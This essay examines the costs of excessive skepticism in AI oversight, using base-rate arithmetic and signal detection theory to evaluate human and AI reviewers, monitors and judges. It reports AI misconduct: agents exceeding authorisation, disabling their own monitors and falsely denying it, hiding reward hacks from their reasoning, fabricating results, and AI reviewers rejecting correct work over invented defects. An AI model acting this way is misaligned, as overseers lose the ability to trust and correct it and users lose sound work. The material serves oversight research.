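# The costs of excessive skepticism in AI oversight and audit

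## What excessive skepticism is, and why AI oversight is prone to it

Excessive skepticism in AI oversight is doubt about the work of AI systems that does more harm than it is likely to prevent, or that causes the people checking the work to find fewer errors than they otherwise would. People now use AI models to write software, draft documents and analyze data. They also run them as *agents*, which carry out a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line, often with nobody watching. Some of this work is wrong, and some of the errors do real damage, so someone has to check it. An *oversight body* is whoever has that job and can block, return or investigate the work. It may be a developer's review team, an outside evaluator or a regulator. No oversight body has time to examine everything closely, and answering even a reasonable *challenge* (a stated objection to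 an output, a test result or a safety claim) takes time that could go to other work.

### Who checks, and what they can do

The simplest checks, such as running a program's tests, need no judgment. Other checks use *AI overseers*, models that judge or audit the work of other models. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, combines fixed rules with an overseer. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, edits inside the agent's own project and harmless actions such as reading a file go through without review. Most other actions go to the overseer, which gives a quick yes or no. If the answer is no, the overseer judges the action again, this time writing out its reasoning. If the overseer still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and usually finds a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, a human takes over. Passing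 an item to a human or to a more intensive check is called *escalation*.

OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for programmers, describes a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning and actions and can send an alert or stop the conversation. There is no general way to resume a stopped conversation, and because the monitor lags behind the agent, the agent may have already completed the action it flags. OpenAI tells its customers that a flag means the agent's actions need review and doesn't prove that anyone did anything wrong.

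Human reviewers can approve an item, reject it or send it back. Outside evaluators often test the checking system itself. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks putting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions to see which ones got past Anthropic's overseer. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Apollo then gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks and tested the repaired overseer on others that Anthropic had never seen. Regulators set duties. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk systems, once those rules take effect, and Article 22 of the EU's data protection law restricts decisions made by machines alone. A token signature won't satisfy Article 22, because regulators want a reviewer with the authority to overrule the machine and the knowledge to weigh the data, as the World Economic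 Forum's *The oversight paradox* notes.

### Why almost any output is open to doubt

AI errors are mostly harder to notice than errors in a human report, where bad writing is often a warning sign. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a paper on the limits of human review, points out that people tend to judge text true when it is easy to process, and that models write fluently whether or not they are right. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, adds that agents are prone to fabricating answers and frequently misstate their confidence. For example, during the research for *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a study of confident mistakes by six language models, AI tools helping with the coding and analysis fabricated a summary of a code review, silently altered an answer key and invented a quotation.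 Manual checking caught all of these errors.

A reviewer can correctly say of any item that it might be confidently wrong. But the remark applies equally to sound and faulty items, so it gives no reason to check one before another.

Many models write out a *chain of thought*, a running account of their steps, before they answer, but this account can leave out what influenced the answer. To test whether the account is faithful, experimenters slip a hint into a multiple-choice question and check whether a model whose answer the hint influenced mentions it. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an earlier experiment with six kinds of hint, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The unfaithful accounts were longer than the faithful ones, so a long account is not a sign of faithfulness. Those two models are now old, but *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*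 (2026) summarizes a 2026 test by Young of 12 models with publicly downloadable parameters. Faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and training method predicted it better than model size.

Training can also make a model's stated reasoning less reliable. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) about a small training run, not part of any production model, in which training acted directly on the written reasoning. The share of reward hacks (shortcuts that earn a good score without doing the task) that the model left out of its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. That is a solid reason to doubt the reasoning of a model trained this way. The general claim that stated reasoning may not be real reasoning is a much weaker reason to doubt a given model, given how widely Young's 12 models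 differed.

AI can now produce objections as easily as it produces the outputs being reviewed. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through a set of AI reviewers. The best single system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. Litvak did not measure false positives, so these results don't show that the reviewing was good or that running every reviewer on every paper is worthwhile. A system that objected to every sentence would also catch nearly all the planted errors. AI reviews are already being submitted in large numbers, and Naito cites an estimate that AI wrote the entire text of 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference.

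### False alarms, misses and base rates

A hypothetical review office receives 10,000 pieces of AI work a week, of which 100 contain a serious error. The *base rate*, the share of items that are faulty before anyone checks them, is 1%. A first check flags 90 of the 100 faulty items and 10% of the 9,900 sound ones.

| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 90 | 990 | 1,080 |
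| Not flagged | 10 | 8,910 | 8,920 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The 990 sound items with a flag are *false alarms*. The 10 faulty items without one are *misses*, unless something catches them later. Although the check is correct for 90% of faulty items and 90% of sound ones, only 90 of the 1,080 flagged items, or 8.3%, are faulty.

The reason is that sound items outnumber faulty ones by 99 to 1, so that a small fraction of the former swamps a large fraction of the latter. If $b$ is the base rate, $h$ the share of faulty items that the check flags and $f$ the share of sound items that it flags, then the faulty share of the flagged pile is

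$$\frac{b\,h}{b\,h+(1-b)\,f}$$

and with $b=0.01$, $h=0.9$ and $f=0.1$ this comes to 0.083. Keep the check and change only the base rate, and the answer moves enormously. With 1,000 faulty items in the 10,000, half of the flagged pile would be faulty. With 10 faulty items, the pile would hold 9 of them and 999 sound ones, so less than 1%.

Real base rates can be lower still. IT Brief UK reported figures that OpenAI released in March 2026 on the monitoring of its own coding agents. Over five months and tens of millions of agent runs, about 1,000 conversations set off a moderate alert, many of them deliberate tests by OpenAI's staff, and no real conversation set off the most serious kind. At most, about one run in ten thousand produced a moderate alert. This isn't quite a base rate, because the monitor may have missed some bad runs. But if bad runs are about that rare, a monitor that wrongly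 flagged even 1% of sound runs would raise roughly 100 false alarms for every bad run.

The invented check is also close to a real one. On 10,000 ordinary actions by its own employees' coding agents, Anthropic found that the quick first stage of its overseer wrongly blocked 8.5%, and on a separate set of 52 real dangerous actions it let 6.6% through. Adding a slower second stage cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. The miss rates are rough because the test had only 52 dangerous actions. At these rates, the quick stage alone would flag about 93 faulty items and 842 sound ones among the review office's 10,000, while both stages together would flag 83 faulty and 40 sound. The second stage would therefore miss about ten more errors and avoid about 800 needless blocks, which is worthwhile only if one missed error does less harm than about 77 needless blocks. Anthropic makes a similar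 distinction by not offering the overseer as a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

### When doubt becomes excessive

Skepticism is excessive when the next challenge takes more resources than the harm it is expected to prevent would justify, or when it reduces the number of errors found.

The comparison of cost and harm concerns the *next* challenge, and the average can mislead here. Let $p$ be the chance that the item is faulty, $d$ the chance that the challenge would expose the fault, $H$ the harm if the fault got through, and $C$ everything the challenge costs, including the chance of blocking good work. The challenge is worth making when

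$$p \times d \times H > C.$$

Suppose that carefully reviewing one item in the example takes an hour and never misses an error. Reviewers would then spend 12 hours for each error they find among the flagged items, and 892 hours for each one among the unflagged items, where there are 10 errors in 8,920 items. If a missed error takes 100 hours to fix, the flagged items are worth reviewing and the rest are not. If it takes 5,000 hours to fix, or injures someone, reviewing all 10,000 items is justified, provided the office has enough staff. A level of doubt that is excessive for marketing copy can therefore be far too low for a drug dose, where an error could do more harm.

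Too much suspicion can even reduce the number of errors found. Suppose the office makes its first check more suspicious, so that it flags 95 of the 100 faulty items and 20% of the sound ones. The reviewers now receive 2,075 items instead of 1,080, with five more faulty items and 990 more sound ones. If they used to recognize 80% of the faulty items they saw and the extra load lowers that to 75%, they now find 71 errors a week instead of 72. A drop of that size is plausible. In a study by Anthropic, people who had already answered 50 or more permission prompts blocked about 5% of dangerous commands, compared with about 17% early in a session. Naito cites evidence of a similar effect in patent offices, where examiners who get fewer hours per application search less, grant more patents, and grant patents of lower average validity.

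The other costs are more ordinary. In the example, 990 sound items a week sit in a queue, which delays everyone waiting for them. Authors rework sound items and sometimes break them. Some good work is never released, which is probably the largest of these costs and the hardest to see, because a wrongly blocked security fix leaves no incident report. Warnings also lose their force, because a reviewer who has learned that eleven flags in twelve are wrong will sensibly expect the next one to be wrong too.

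The harm a false alarm does depends heavily on how the checker handles the flagged item. In Claude Code, a false alarm usually requires only one retry, which Anthropic says makes false alarms survivable. But when an agent runs with no human to ask, repeated blocks end the whole process. With OpenAI's monitor, a false alarm can stop a conversation that nobody can restart. An oversight body can tolerate many more false alarms if it limits the harm each one does.

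### The case that oversight is too lax

Plenty of evidence suggests that reviewers are more often too trusting than too skeptical. According to Anthropic, users of Claude Code approve 97% of the permission prompts they see. That figure alone proves little, since a flawless reviewer in the office above would approve 99% of items. Stronger evidence comes from an accompanying experiment, in which Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session where one prompt had been swapped for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused it, while Auto mode, Anthropic's AI overseer, blocked 937 (89%) of the same 1,053 commands. Anthropic was testing its own product, the testers had no code of their own at risk, and the announcement gives no false-alarm rate alongside the 89%. Even so, 13.6% is a very low refusal rate for people who were there to read the prompts.

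Experts do better but still miss many errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI judge's verdicts on teaching videos, including some verdicts with planted errors. They caught 44% of the errors and wrongly disputed 10% of the correct verdicts. They also didn't often act on the problems they noticed, revising their own ratings in 21% of the cases with a planted error and 17% of those without. *The oversight paradox* offers two explanations for weak review. First, people come to trust a machine that is usually right. In flight-simulator studies, professional pilots made errors around 55% of the time even when the information they needed was in front of them. Second, reviewers who no longer do the work themselves slowly lose the skill to judge it.

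If reviewers who perform like the EduPanel experts checked the review office's 1,080 flagged items, they would catch about 40 of the 90 errors and reject 99 sound items. A critic could fairly call them lax for the 50 errors they let through and paranoid for the sound items they rejected. Telling them to be more suspicious would help them catch more errors, but they would also reject more sound items. They are poor at telling the two apart, and that ability is separate from how readily they reject items.

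The most serious evidence that oversight is too lax comes from OpenAI's own disclosures. In September 2026 the company published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports of models behaving in unexpected or concerning ways. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company's public list had grown to 19 incidents by the middle of October. Broadly, agents had exceeded what anyone had authorized to finish a task. Most of the incidents took place in May or June, and OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later.

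A few days later, OpenAI described two newer cases, both from October, in which agents had weakened the systems that monitor them. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that the agents treated routine coding instructions as permission to do this, and that one of them then falsely denied it. OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation yet. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also seen several other cases of agents launching software with the monitoring switched off. Anyone who had said in the spring that agents might be misbehaving unseen would have been right.

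### Where doubt should go

These incidents suggest that OpenAI needed wider monitoring more than it needed greater suspicion across the board. Forlini reports that OpenAI afterwards extended its monitoring to all of its reinforcement learning (training by reward) and evaluation traffic. Some of that traffic had therefore been unmonitored, and a stricter monitor would have found nothing there. The nonprofit evaluator METR reached a similar view from a wider set of cases. As of mid-2026, METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* included 25 incidents with elements of both overreach and deception, and 5 in which the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. METR judged that routine monitoring, if applied, could have caught every incident on the list.

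The review office shows how large the difference can be. Suppose that, besides its 10,000 items, another 500 a week go out without going through the first check. At the same base rate, they contain 5 errors. Running the ordinary check on them would produce about 54 flags and catch 4 or 5 of those errors, which is about 12 flags to review for each error found. Applying the more suspicious setting described earlier to the original 10,000 items finds 5 extra errors but adds 995 flags, or 199 for each extra error. The office would therefore review about sixteen times as many flags per extra error by raising suspicion as by checking the 500 items.

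METR based its judgment on the fact that no agent on its list had effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence. The October cases weaken that assurance and give reason to doubt whether the monitor is still on. This doubt is worth having because it is easy to settle definitively. The answer has to come from a source the agent can't alter, though, since one agent's own account was false.

A check can be in place and still not be good enough. In one of the incidents, an automated grader examined the agent's work and marked some of the offending responses correct. Fields also differ in how much checking they need. Reid and colleagues observe that mistakes in software tend to surface quickly because a program can test the output, whereas legal work has to wait for a qualified practitioner's assessment, and errors in a bad long-range plan may compound at every step. An hour of checking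 is probably more useful where nothing else will expose the mistake.

The kind of doubt matters as well as where it is directed. Seven of Litvak's 100 planted errors were missed by every system in the test, and all seven were omissions, information Litvak had deleted from a paper. A reviewer could find them only by asking what was missing, not by objecting more strongly to the sentences that remained.

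## Measuring whether reviewers find more errors or only reject more

A reviewer who starts catching more errors may have become better at telling faulty work from sound work, or may simply be rejecting more of everything. The count of errors caught rises in both cases, so an oversight body that tracks only that count will credit a reviewer for being suspicious. To distinguish the two, it must also record how much sound work the reviewer rejects.

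### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory turns those two records into two separate measures. It assumes that every item shows some amount of trouble and that the reviewer rejects everything above a cut-off. Faulty items show more trouble on average than sound ones, but the two groups overlap. *Sensitivity*, written $d'$, is the distance between the averages of the two groups, in standard deviations. The *criterion*, $c$, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between those averages. When $c$ is zero, the share of faulty items the reviewer misses equals the share of sound items it wrongly rejects. A more suspicious reviewer has a lower $c$.

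Both measures follow from the hit rate $H$, the share of faulty items that the reviewer rejects, and the false-alarm rate $F$, the share of sound items that the reviewer rejects:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\frac{z(H)+z(F)}{2}$$

Here $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so $z(50\%)=0$, $z(90\%)=1.28$ and $z(10\%)=-1.28$. Spreadsheets have a function for this conversion.

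The first check in the review office flags 90% of faulty items and 10% of sound ones, which gives a $d'$ of 2.56 and a $c$ of 0. Suppose the office makes the check more suspicious, and it now flags 95% of faulty items and 18% of sound ones. Then $z(95\%)=1.64$ and $z(18\%)=-0.92$, so $d'$ is still 2.56 and $c$ has fallen to about −0.36. The check is no better at telling the two kinds of item apart. Each week it catches 5 more errors and raises 792 more false alarms, or 158 for every extra error. (The stricter setting in the previous section, which flagged 20% of sound items, was slightly worse again, with a $d'$ of 2.49.)

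The same arithmetic puts some of the real checkers from the previous section on one scale.

| Checker | Hits | False alarms | $d'$ | $c$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Office's first check | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 |
| Same check, more suspicious | 95% | 18% | 2.56 | −0.36 |
| EduPanel experts | 44% | 10% | 1.13 | 0.72 |
| Claude Code's overseer, quick stage only | 93.4% | 8.5% | 2.88 | −0.07 |
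| Claude Code's overseer, both stages | 83% | 0.4% | 3.61 | 0.85 |

If the EduPanel experts became suspicious enough to catch 90% of errors but were no better at telling errors from sound work, they would also reject 56% of sound work. The office's flagged pile would then contain about 554 sound items a week instead of 99. To catch more errors without rejecting more sound work, the experts need better evidence or training.

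The second stage of Anthropic's overseer made it much less likely to block actions, but also better at telling dangerous actions from safe ones. If Anthropic had only made the quick first stage block less readily, until false alarms fell to 0.4%, the overseer would have caught about 59% of dangerous actions. With the second stage, it caught 83% at the same false alarm rate. Both detection rates are rough because the test was small.

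A criterion of zero is not automatically the right one. If a miss costs $K$ times as much as a false alarm and $b$ is the base rate, the cheapest criterion is

$$c^{*} = \frac{1}{d'}\,\ln\frac{1-b}{b\,K}$$

At the office's base rate of 1%, a $c$ of zero is right if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is 250 times as bad, the more suspicious setting is right. If it is only 10 times as bad, the check should be far more tolerant, with a $c$ of about 0.9. So $c$ alone isn't enough to judge whether a reviewer is too suspicious, and it has to be compared with how bad each kind of mistake is.

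Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, caution that the formulas assume sound items vary as much as faulty ones in how faulty they look. If they don't, a reviewer can appear to gain or lose sensitivity just by moving the cut-off. The office can avoid this by asking reviewers for a rating instead of a yes or no, then working out hits and false alarms at every possible cut-off and plotting one against the other. The further the resulting *receiver operating characteristic* curve bows away from the diagonal, the better the reviewer's sensitivity.

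Measured $c$ can also fall without the reviewer moving a cut-off, if something makes all the items look worse, both sound and faulty. New instructions might correct a badly placed cut-off, but if the presentation makes everything look suspicious, the office should change the presentation.

### Planting items with known answers

An office can't tell from its ordinary work what share of faulty items its reviewers reject, or what share of sound ones, because it doesn't know which of the items it passed were faulty. To measure these rates, it has to slip in some items that it already knows are faulty or sound.

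The known-bad items can be old errors that once got through, or sound items with one realistic fault added. The known-good items need just as much care, because if one contains a fault nobody noticed, a reviewer who finds it will be recorded as raising a false alarm. Planted items should look like ordinary ones, and someone has to remove them before release. The office then counts the rejections in each group and applies the two formulas.

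With 100 planted items of each kind, and rates near those of the office's first check, the estimate of $d'$ is accurate to about ±0.5 and that of $c$ to about ±0.25. This is enough to notice a reviewer becoming markedly more suspicious, but showing that a reviewer's hit rate has risen from 90% to 95% takes roughly 430 faulty items before the change and another 430 after it. Planting 100 faulty items in a single week would double the number of faulty items in the office's queue and might change how reviewers behave, so it is better to spread them over a couple of months.

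Perfect scores need a small adjustment because $z(100\%)$ is infinite. The usual fix adds half an item to each count and one item to each total, so 50 catches out of 50 become 50.5 out of 51, or 99%.

### How accounts of checking change an AI overseer's verdicts

*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this kind on five AI overseers. In one of its 19 tasks, a user wants a cheap French restaurant in Nashville with good food and good service. The overseer sees four restaurants, seven excerpts from Yelp reviews and an assistant's recommendation, which it must accept or reject. Half of the recommendations are correct. Each of the others breaks exactly one requirement, and one of the reviews always reveals the fault. In this case, a review complains about an 80-dollar "substandard meal for two".

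Chen and colleagues kept the recommendation and the reviews fixed and varied the account of how the assistant had reached its answer. Every overseer judged each recommendation with no account, with a four-step summary, with a seven-step account that went through every requirement, and with an eight-step version in which the assistant also claimed to have re-examined one requirement and confirmed it. When a recommendation was faulty, this was the requirement it broke. The experimenters also tested the reviews with and without labels naming the restaurant each one described. They ran every combination three times and obtained 4,551 usable judgments.

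Confident accounts of checking did not make the overseers accept more bad work, despite practitioners' worry that they would. The overseers rejected 99.3% of faulty recommendations with no account and 100% with a long one, and they named the right fault 98% of the time. But false alarms rose. With unlabelled reviews, the five overseers together rejected 39% of correct recommendations with no account, 50% with the summary and 60% with either of the longer accounts. The criterion fell from −0.94 to about −1.6. Length alone doesn't explain the rise in false alarms, since the eight-step account raised no more of them than the seven-step one.

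Chen and colleagues conclude that the overseers became more suspicious without becoming less able to tell sound work from flawed work, because $d'$ rose from 2.42 to 2.66 as the accounts got longer. The $d'$ result is weaker than the false-alarm counts because, with no misses in about 285 judgments, its value depends almost entirely on the adjustment for perfect scores. If the true miss rate with a long account were 1%, which the data can't rule out, $d'$ would be about 2.07 and the overseers would have lost some sensitivity too. Either way, they rejected far more sound work and had almost no room to catch more errors.

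The models behind this average also differed widely. With unlabelled reviews, the longest account raised the false alarm rate only from 22% to 30% in one of the two Claude Opus models and from 26% to 37% in the other, and neither rise was statistically significant. The three models with publicly downloadable parameters were much more susceptible.

| Overseer | No account, no labels | Longest account, no labels | No account, labels | Longest account, labels |
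| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-next-80b | 58% | 96% | 25% | 65% |
| MiniMax-m2.5 | 53% | 75% | 26% | 54% |
| Gemma-3-27b | 37% | 58% | 5% | 30% |

Labels helped all the overseers, and their stated reasons suggest why. In about 60% of the false alarms without labels, overseers complained, fairly, that they couldn't tell which restaurant a review described. None made that complaint when the labels were there. An office whose software strips the source from each piece of evidence is creating false alarms that it could remove with little effort.

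Even with labels, however, false alarms rose with the length of the account. In about half of the false alarms that remained, the overseer cited supposed evidence against the recommendation. In most of the rest, it rejected the recommendation because no review confirmed a particular requirement, treating "not proven" as "wrong". A longer account contains more claims that such an overseer can find unproven.

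Sending only low-confidence rejections to a human would not catch Qwen3-next's mistakes, because its average confidence was 94.4 out of 100 when it rejected a correct recommendation and 94.9 when it accepted one. Gemma's confidence was more useful, averaging 75.6 for wrong rejections and 91.3 for right acceptances, and Claude Opus 4.6 showed a similar gap. An office has to check whether an overseer's confidence is lower when it is wrong before relying on it.

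Chen and colleagues also calculate that if half of all items are faulty, giving the overseer a detailed account instead of none is worthwhile only if a miss does about 15 times as much harm as a false alarm. But half is an extremely high base rate. At the office's 1%, the same change is worthwhile only if a miss does about 1,500 times as much harm.

The experiment covers one narrow kind of task, and its two steadiest overseers come from the same company, so it can't explain what makes a model resistant. A bigger limitation is that the overseers could find the evidence of every fault just by reading what was on the screen. A persuasive account may do more harm when the fault is hard to see.

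### Asking for explanations and repairs

LLM code reviewers can become more suspicious simply because of what they are asked to write. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models more than 700 programming tasks, each with a correct and a faulty solution, and didn't let them run the code. In one prompt, they asked only whether the code met the requirement. In a second, they also asked for an explanation, and in a third, for an explanation and a repair if the answer was no.

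On the largest set of tasks, GPT-4o wrongly rejected 36% of correct programs with the plain question, 74% when it also had to explain and 88% when it had to repair as well. These false alarms rose from 184 to 451, while the number of faulty programs it accepted fell from 19 to nearly none. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed much less on the same tasks, but it is the cleaner example because it never came near a perfect score. Between the plain question and the full prompt, its false alarms rose from 58.5% to 62.3% and its misses fell from 6.6% to 5.4%. Its $d'$ works out at 1.29 for both prompts, while $c$ falls from −0.86 to −0.96, so the longer prompt made it slightly more inclined to reject programs but no better at telling correct ones from faulty ones.

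The effect wasn't universal. Asking for an explanation barely changed Gemini 2.0 Flash, and on one set of tasks it made Mistral Small more accepting. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so their error rates are weak evidence about current ones. The experiment is still a good reason to test a prompt on correct code before using it, even when the prompt sounds like an obvious improvement, as asking for reasons does.

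Jin and Chen sorted the explanations that accompanied 4,190 wrongful rejections.

| Stated reason | Share | What the model claimed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logic error | 48.2% | The method is wrong or lacks a step |
| Added requirement | 14.1% | The code breaks a rule that the task never contained |
| Boundary error | 13.2% | The code is off by one or mishandles a limit |
| Misread specification | 11.7% | The code breaks a requirement that the model had misunderstood |
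| Eight other categories | 12.8% | Various, including imagined crashes, slowness and poor style |

The models rarely complained about style or speed. Most of their objections alleged defects that the code didn't have, and the largest group of these often didn't include an input on which the code would fail. Requiring a *witness*, a specific and checkable piece of evidence such as a failing test, would therefore screen out many of these objections.

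Some of the rejections may have been reasonable, though. Programming tasks in such collections can be ambiguous, and Jin and Chen acknowledge that the official solution may reflect only one of several valid readings of the task. A model that rejects that solution because it interpreted the task differently hasn't necessarily made up an error.

The repairs also provided an unplanned check on the model's rejections. When the model rejected a program and supplied a corrected version, Jin and Chen ran both on the task's existing tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o wrote from the description. They overturned the rejection if both versions passed and behaved identically, since the repair had fixed nothing, or if the original passed and the repair failed. They upheld it if the original failed and the repair passed. If both failed, they went back to the existing tests and let the model reconsider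 up to twice.

Averaged over the five models, this cut false alarms from 55% to 16% on one set of tasks, from 69% to 29% on another and from 51% to 24% on the third. Misses rose by at most a couple of percentage points. An office should expect a smaller improvement, because the benchmarks came with tests that the correct programs were bound to pass. An office with tests that good can use them to reject faulty code directly and has much less need of a reviewer's opinion. Where tests are weak or missing, the method is limited by the quality of the tests that a person or model writes for it.

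### AI judges that accept too much

These two experiments don't show that AI overseers are generally too suspicious. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of the automatic checkers that developers use to reward a model for correct answers during training. It found that model judges mostly err by accepting wrong answers, while fixed rules that compare an answer with an answer key mostly err by rejecting right ones. In one study, a model judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems and rejected 16.2% of right ones. These rates give a $d'$ of about 1.4 and a $c$ of about +0.28, which is on the tolerant side of the midpoint. A rule-based checker on the same problems accepted no wrong answers but rejected 10.4% of right ones, typically a risk when an answer's format is unexpected.

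Some lapses are much worse. According to Gupta and Joshi, developers have seen judges approve a response that consisted only of a colon. In one experiment, adding single symbols or stock opening phrases raised Llama-3-70B's acceptance rate for wrong answers to 80.6% on average. A model in training can learn to produce whatever such a judge approves. During training, a wrongful acceptance often does more damage than a wrongful rejection, which only withholds a deserved reward.

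One mathematics judge accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones, and software tests written by models often reject correct repairs. Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether an AI checker is too lax or too strict depends on what it checks and who built it.

They also report that a checker's performance can change when the work changes. One judge without an answer key caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. It almost never rejected right answers to the easiest problems, but rejected 49% of right answers to the hardest. An office that plants the same easy faults every year could record a steady $d'$ while its reviewers miss most of the errors in newer work. The office has to take its planted items from the models and tasks that reviewers currently face.

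Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested a way to make AI judges stricter without making them more suspicious of everything. A strong model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle and argued for its answer, and a weaker model judged it. In some runs, another copy of the strong model acted as a critic, stating whether it agreed with the answer and why before the judge decided. The critic could agree, whereas many earlier debate experiments required one side to object.

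The critic helped in three of the five pairings of models. In those three, judges endorsed 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong answers and rejected right answers about as often as without the critic, so their sensitivity was higher. When critics made mistakes, they mostly endorsed wrong answers rather than inventing objections. Unlike Jin and Chen's reviewers, they erred toward approval, even though their only job was to criticize.

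In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers, and the judge did less checking once it had the critic's opinion. In one pairing, the judge had verified the answer in 82% of its correct verdicts without the critic, but in only 31% with it. A second AI opinion is thus worth adding only if it is more accurate than the first and the judge checks it. Both conditions can be measured in advance. Extra rounds of argument added nothing, so one independent critique is enough for this purpose.

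Another experiment bears directly on the main gap in Chen and colleagues' work, which is what happens when faults are hard to see. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked models to audit C and C++ code for security holes and gave them notes from an analysis program, some of them false. The false notes were either assurances that a missing safety check was present or alarms that an existing check was missing. Across 916 pairs of faulty and repaired functions, false assurances lowered detection of real holes by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models looked for the supposedly missing check and often found it.

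This gullibility didn't appear in the restaurant task. The two experiments differ in several ways, including who supplies the reassurance, but a likely reason is that a missing line of code is much harder to notice than a review complaining about the price. Telling the models to doubt the notes didn't reliably help. When one model verified each note in a separate step and was then shown which notes had failed, its accuracy with false assurances present rose by 12 points. A second model gained less, and its gain could have been due to chance.

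### Training people to be suspicious

People confused suspicion with skill long before AI. *He's guilty!* (Meissner and Kassin, 2002) used signal detection theory to examine how well people tell lies from truth in police interviews. Neither training nor experience improved observers' ability to tell the two apart, but both seemed to make them more likely to say that a suspect was lying.

Kassin, Meissner and Norwick (2005) describe interviews in which volunteers who had committed one of four mock crimes denied it on tape. Observers trained in a well-known method of spotting deception were less accurate than untrained ones, and more confident. Experienced detectives who later watched the tapes were no more accurate than students, but were more confident and accused more truthful people. The detectives might have looked like better judges than the students if anyone had counted only the liars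 they caught.

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham found something similar in games that teach people to recognize misinformation. In *Bad News*, the best known of these games, the player builds a social media following by spreading falsehoods, and is supposed to learn how misinformation works by doing so. Earlier studies had reported that players rated fake headlines as less reliable afterwards. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalyzed five of those studies, looking at the true headlines as well. Where the true and fake headlines were comparable, players had become more inclined to rate every headline as false, but no better at telling true from fake.

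More ordinary measures can have the same side effect. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken et al., 2024) reports three online survey experiments on fact-checks, media-literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation. All of these measures reduced belief in false information, but they also made accurate information seem less credible.

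People may already lean toward doubt before anyone trains them. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, pooled 67 articles covering 194,438 participants and found that people are better at recognizing false news as false than true news as true. Claude Code's users, by contrast, approve almost everything. A person's criterion evidently depends on the task, so it would be unwise to assume that a new group of reviewers is naturally too trusting or too doubtful.

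One study of 1,002 people in India found that the game *Bad News* clearly improved discrimination, but all its participants saw one set of headlines before the game and another set after it, so the second set may just have been easier. In *Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham repeated the design with 150 Indian participants but swapped the two sets for about half of them, and the improvement disappeared. An office that tests its reviewers before and after training can have the same problem, and should swap its planted items in the same way.

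The games' defenders have since analyzed considerably more data than the critics had, using the kind of analysis the critics asked for. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, pooled 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that games and videos improved discrimination without making people more skeptical overall. But as Stafford points out in *Helping people spot misinformation*, the experiments all come from the inoculation researchers' own group, so a flaw in how the group designs its test items could affect all 33. Hoes and colleagues, who collected their own data, found that general skepticism rose, although they tested different interventions. Together, these findings suggest that training in suspicion sometimes improves judgment, but that counting the fakes people catch isn't enough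 to tell whether it has.

The content of the training probably matters. *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, by Leder, Schellinger and colleagues, tests exercises in which players of the game *Bad News* judge items and learn whether they were right. In one experiment with 2,558 people, those who only played the game became more doubtful of all headlines and no better at telling true ones from false. Those who also did the exercises improved, though only by 0.06 of a standard deviation, and their general doubt grew less than half as much. Planted items make this kind of feedback easy to give, because the office already knows the answers. It should tell reviewers about the sound items they rejected as well as the faulty ones they missed, since feedback on misses alone would push them towards rejecting more.

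## Deciding who must prove what

Even a good reviewer will be unsure about some items, and the oversight body still has to release them or hold them back. Without a rule for these cases, the outcome depends on how cautious the person on duty is.

### Three separate choices

"The developer should have to prove it" is ambiguous. An oversight body has to choose who must bring evidence first, who loses if the evidence is inconclusive, and how strong the evidence must be. The rule on who loses is the *burden of proof*, and the required strength is the *standard of proof*. *Burden of Proof* (Kaplow, 2012), an economic analysis of the rules courts use, draws the same distinctions and finds that legal scholars have written surprisingly little about how strong the evidence should be.

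A law can decide who must produce evidence separately from who loses if the evidence is inconclusive. For example, it could make an AI developer hand over all its test results but still let it release the model unless an outside evaluator finds a danger. A stricter law could require the same results but forbid release until they showed that the risk was low. If the results were inconclusive, the developer could release the model under the first law but not the second. People who disagree about "the burden of proof" may therefore agree about which test results the developer must hand over.

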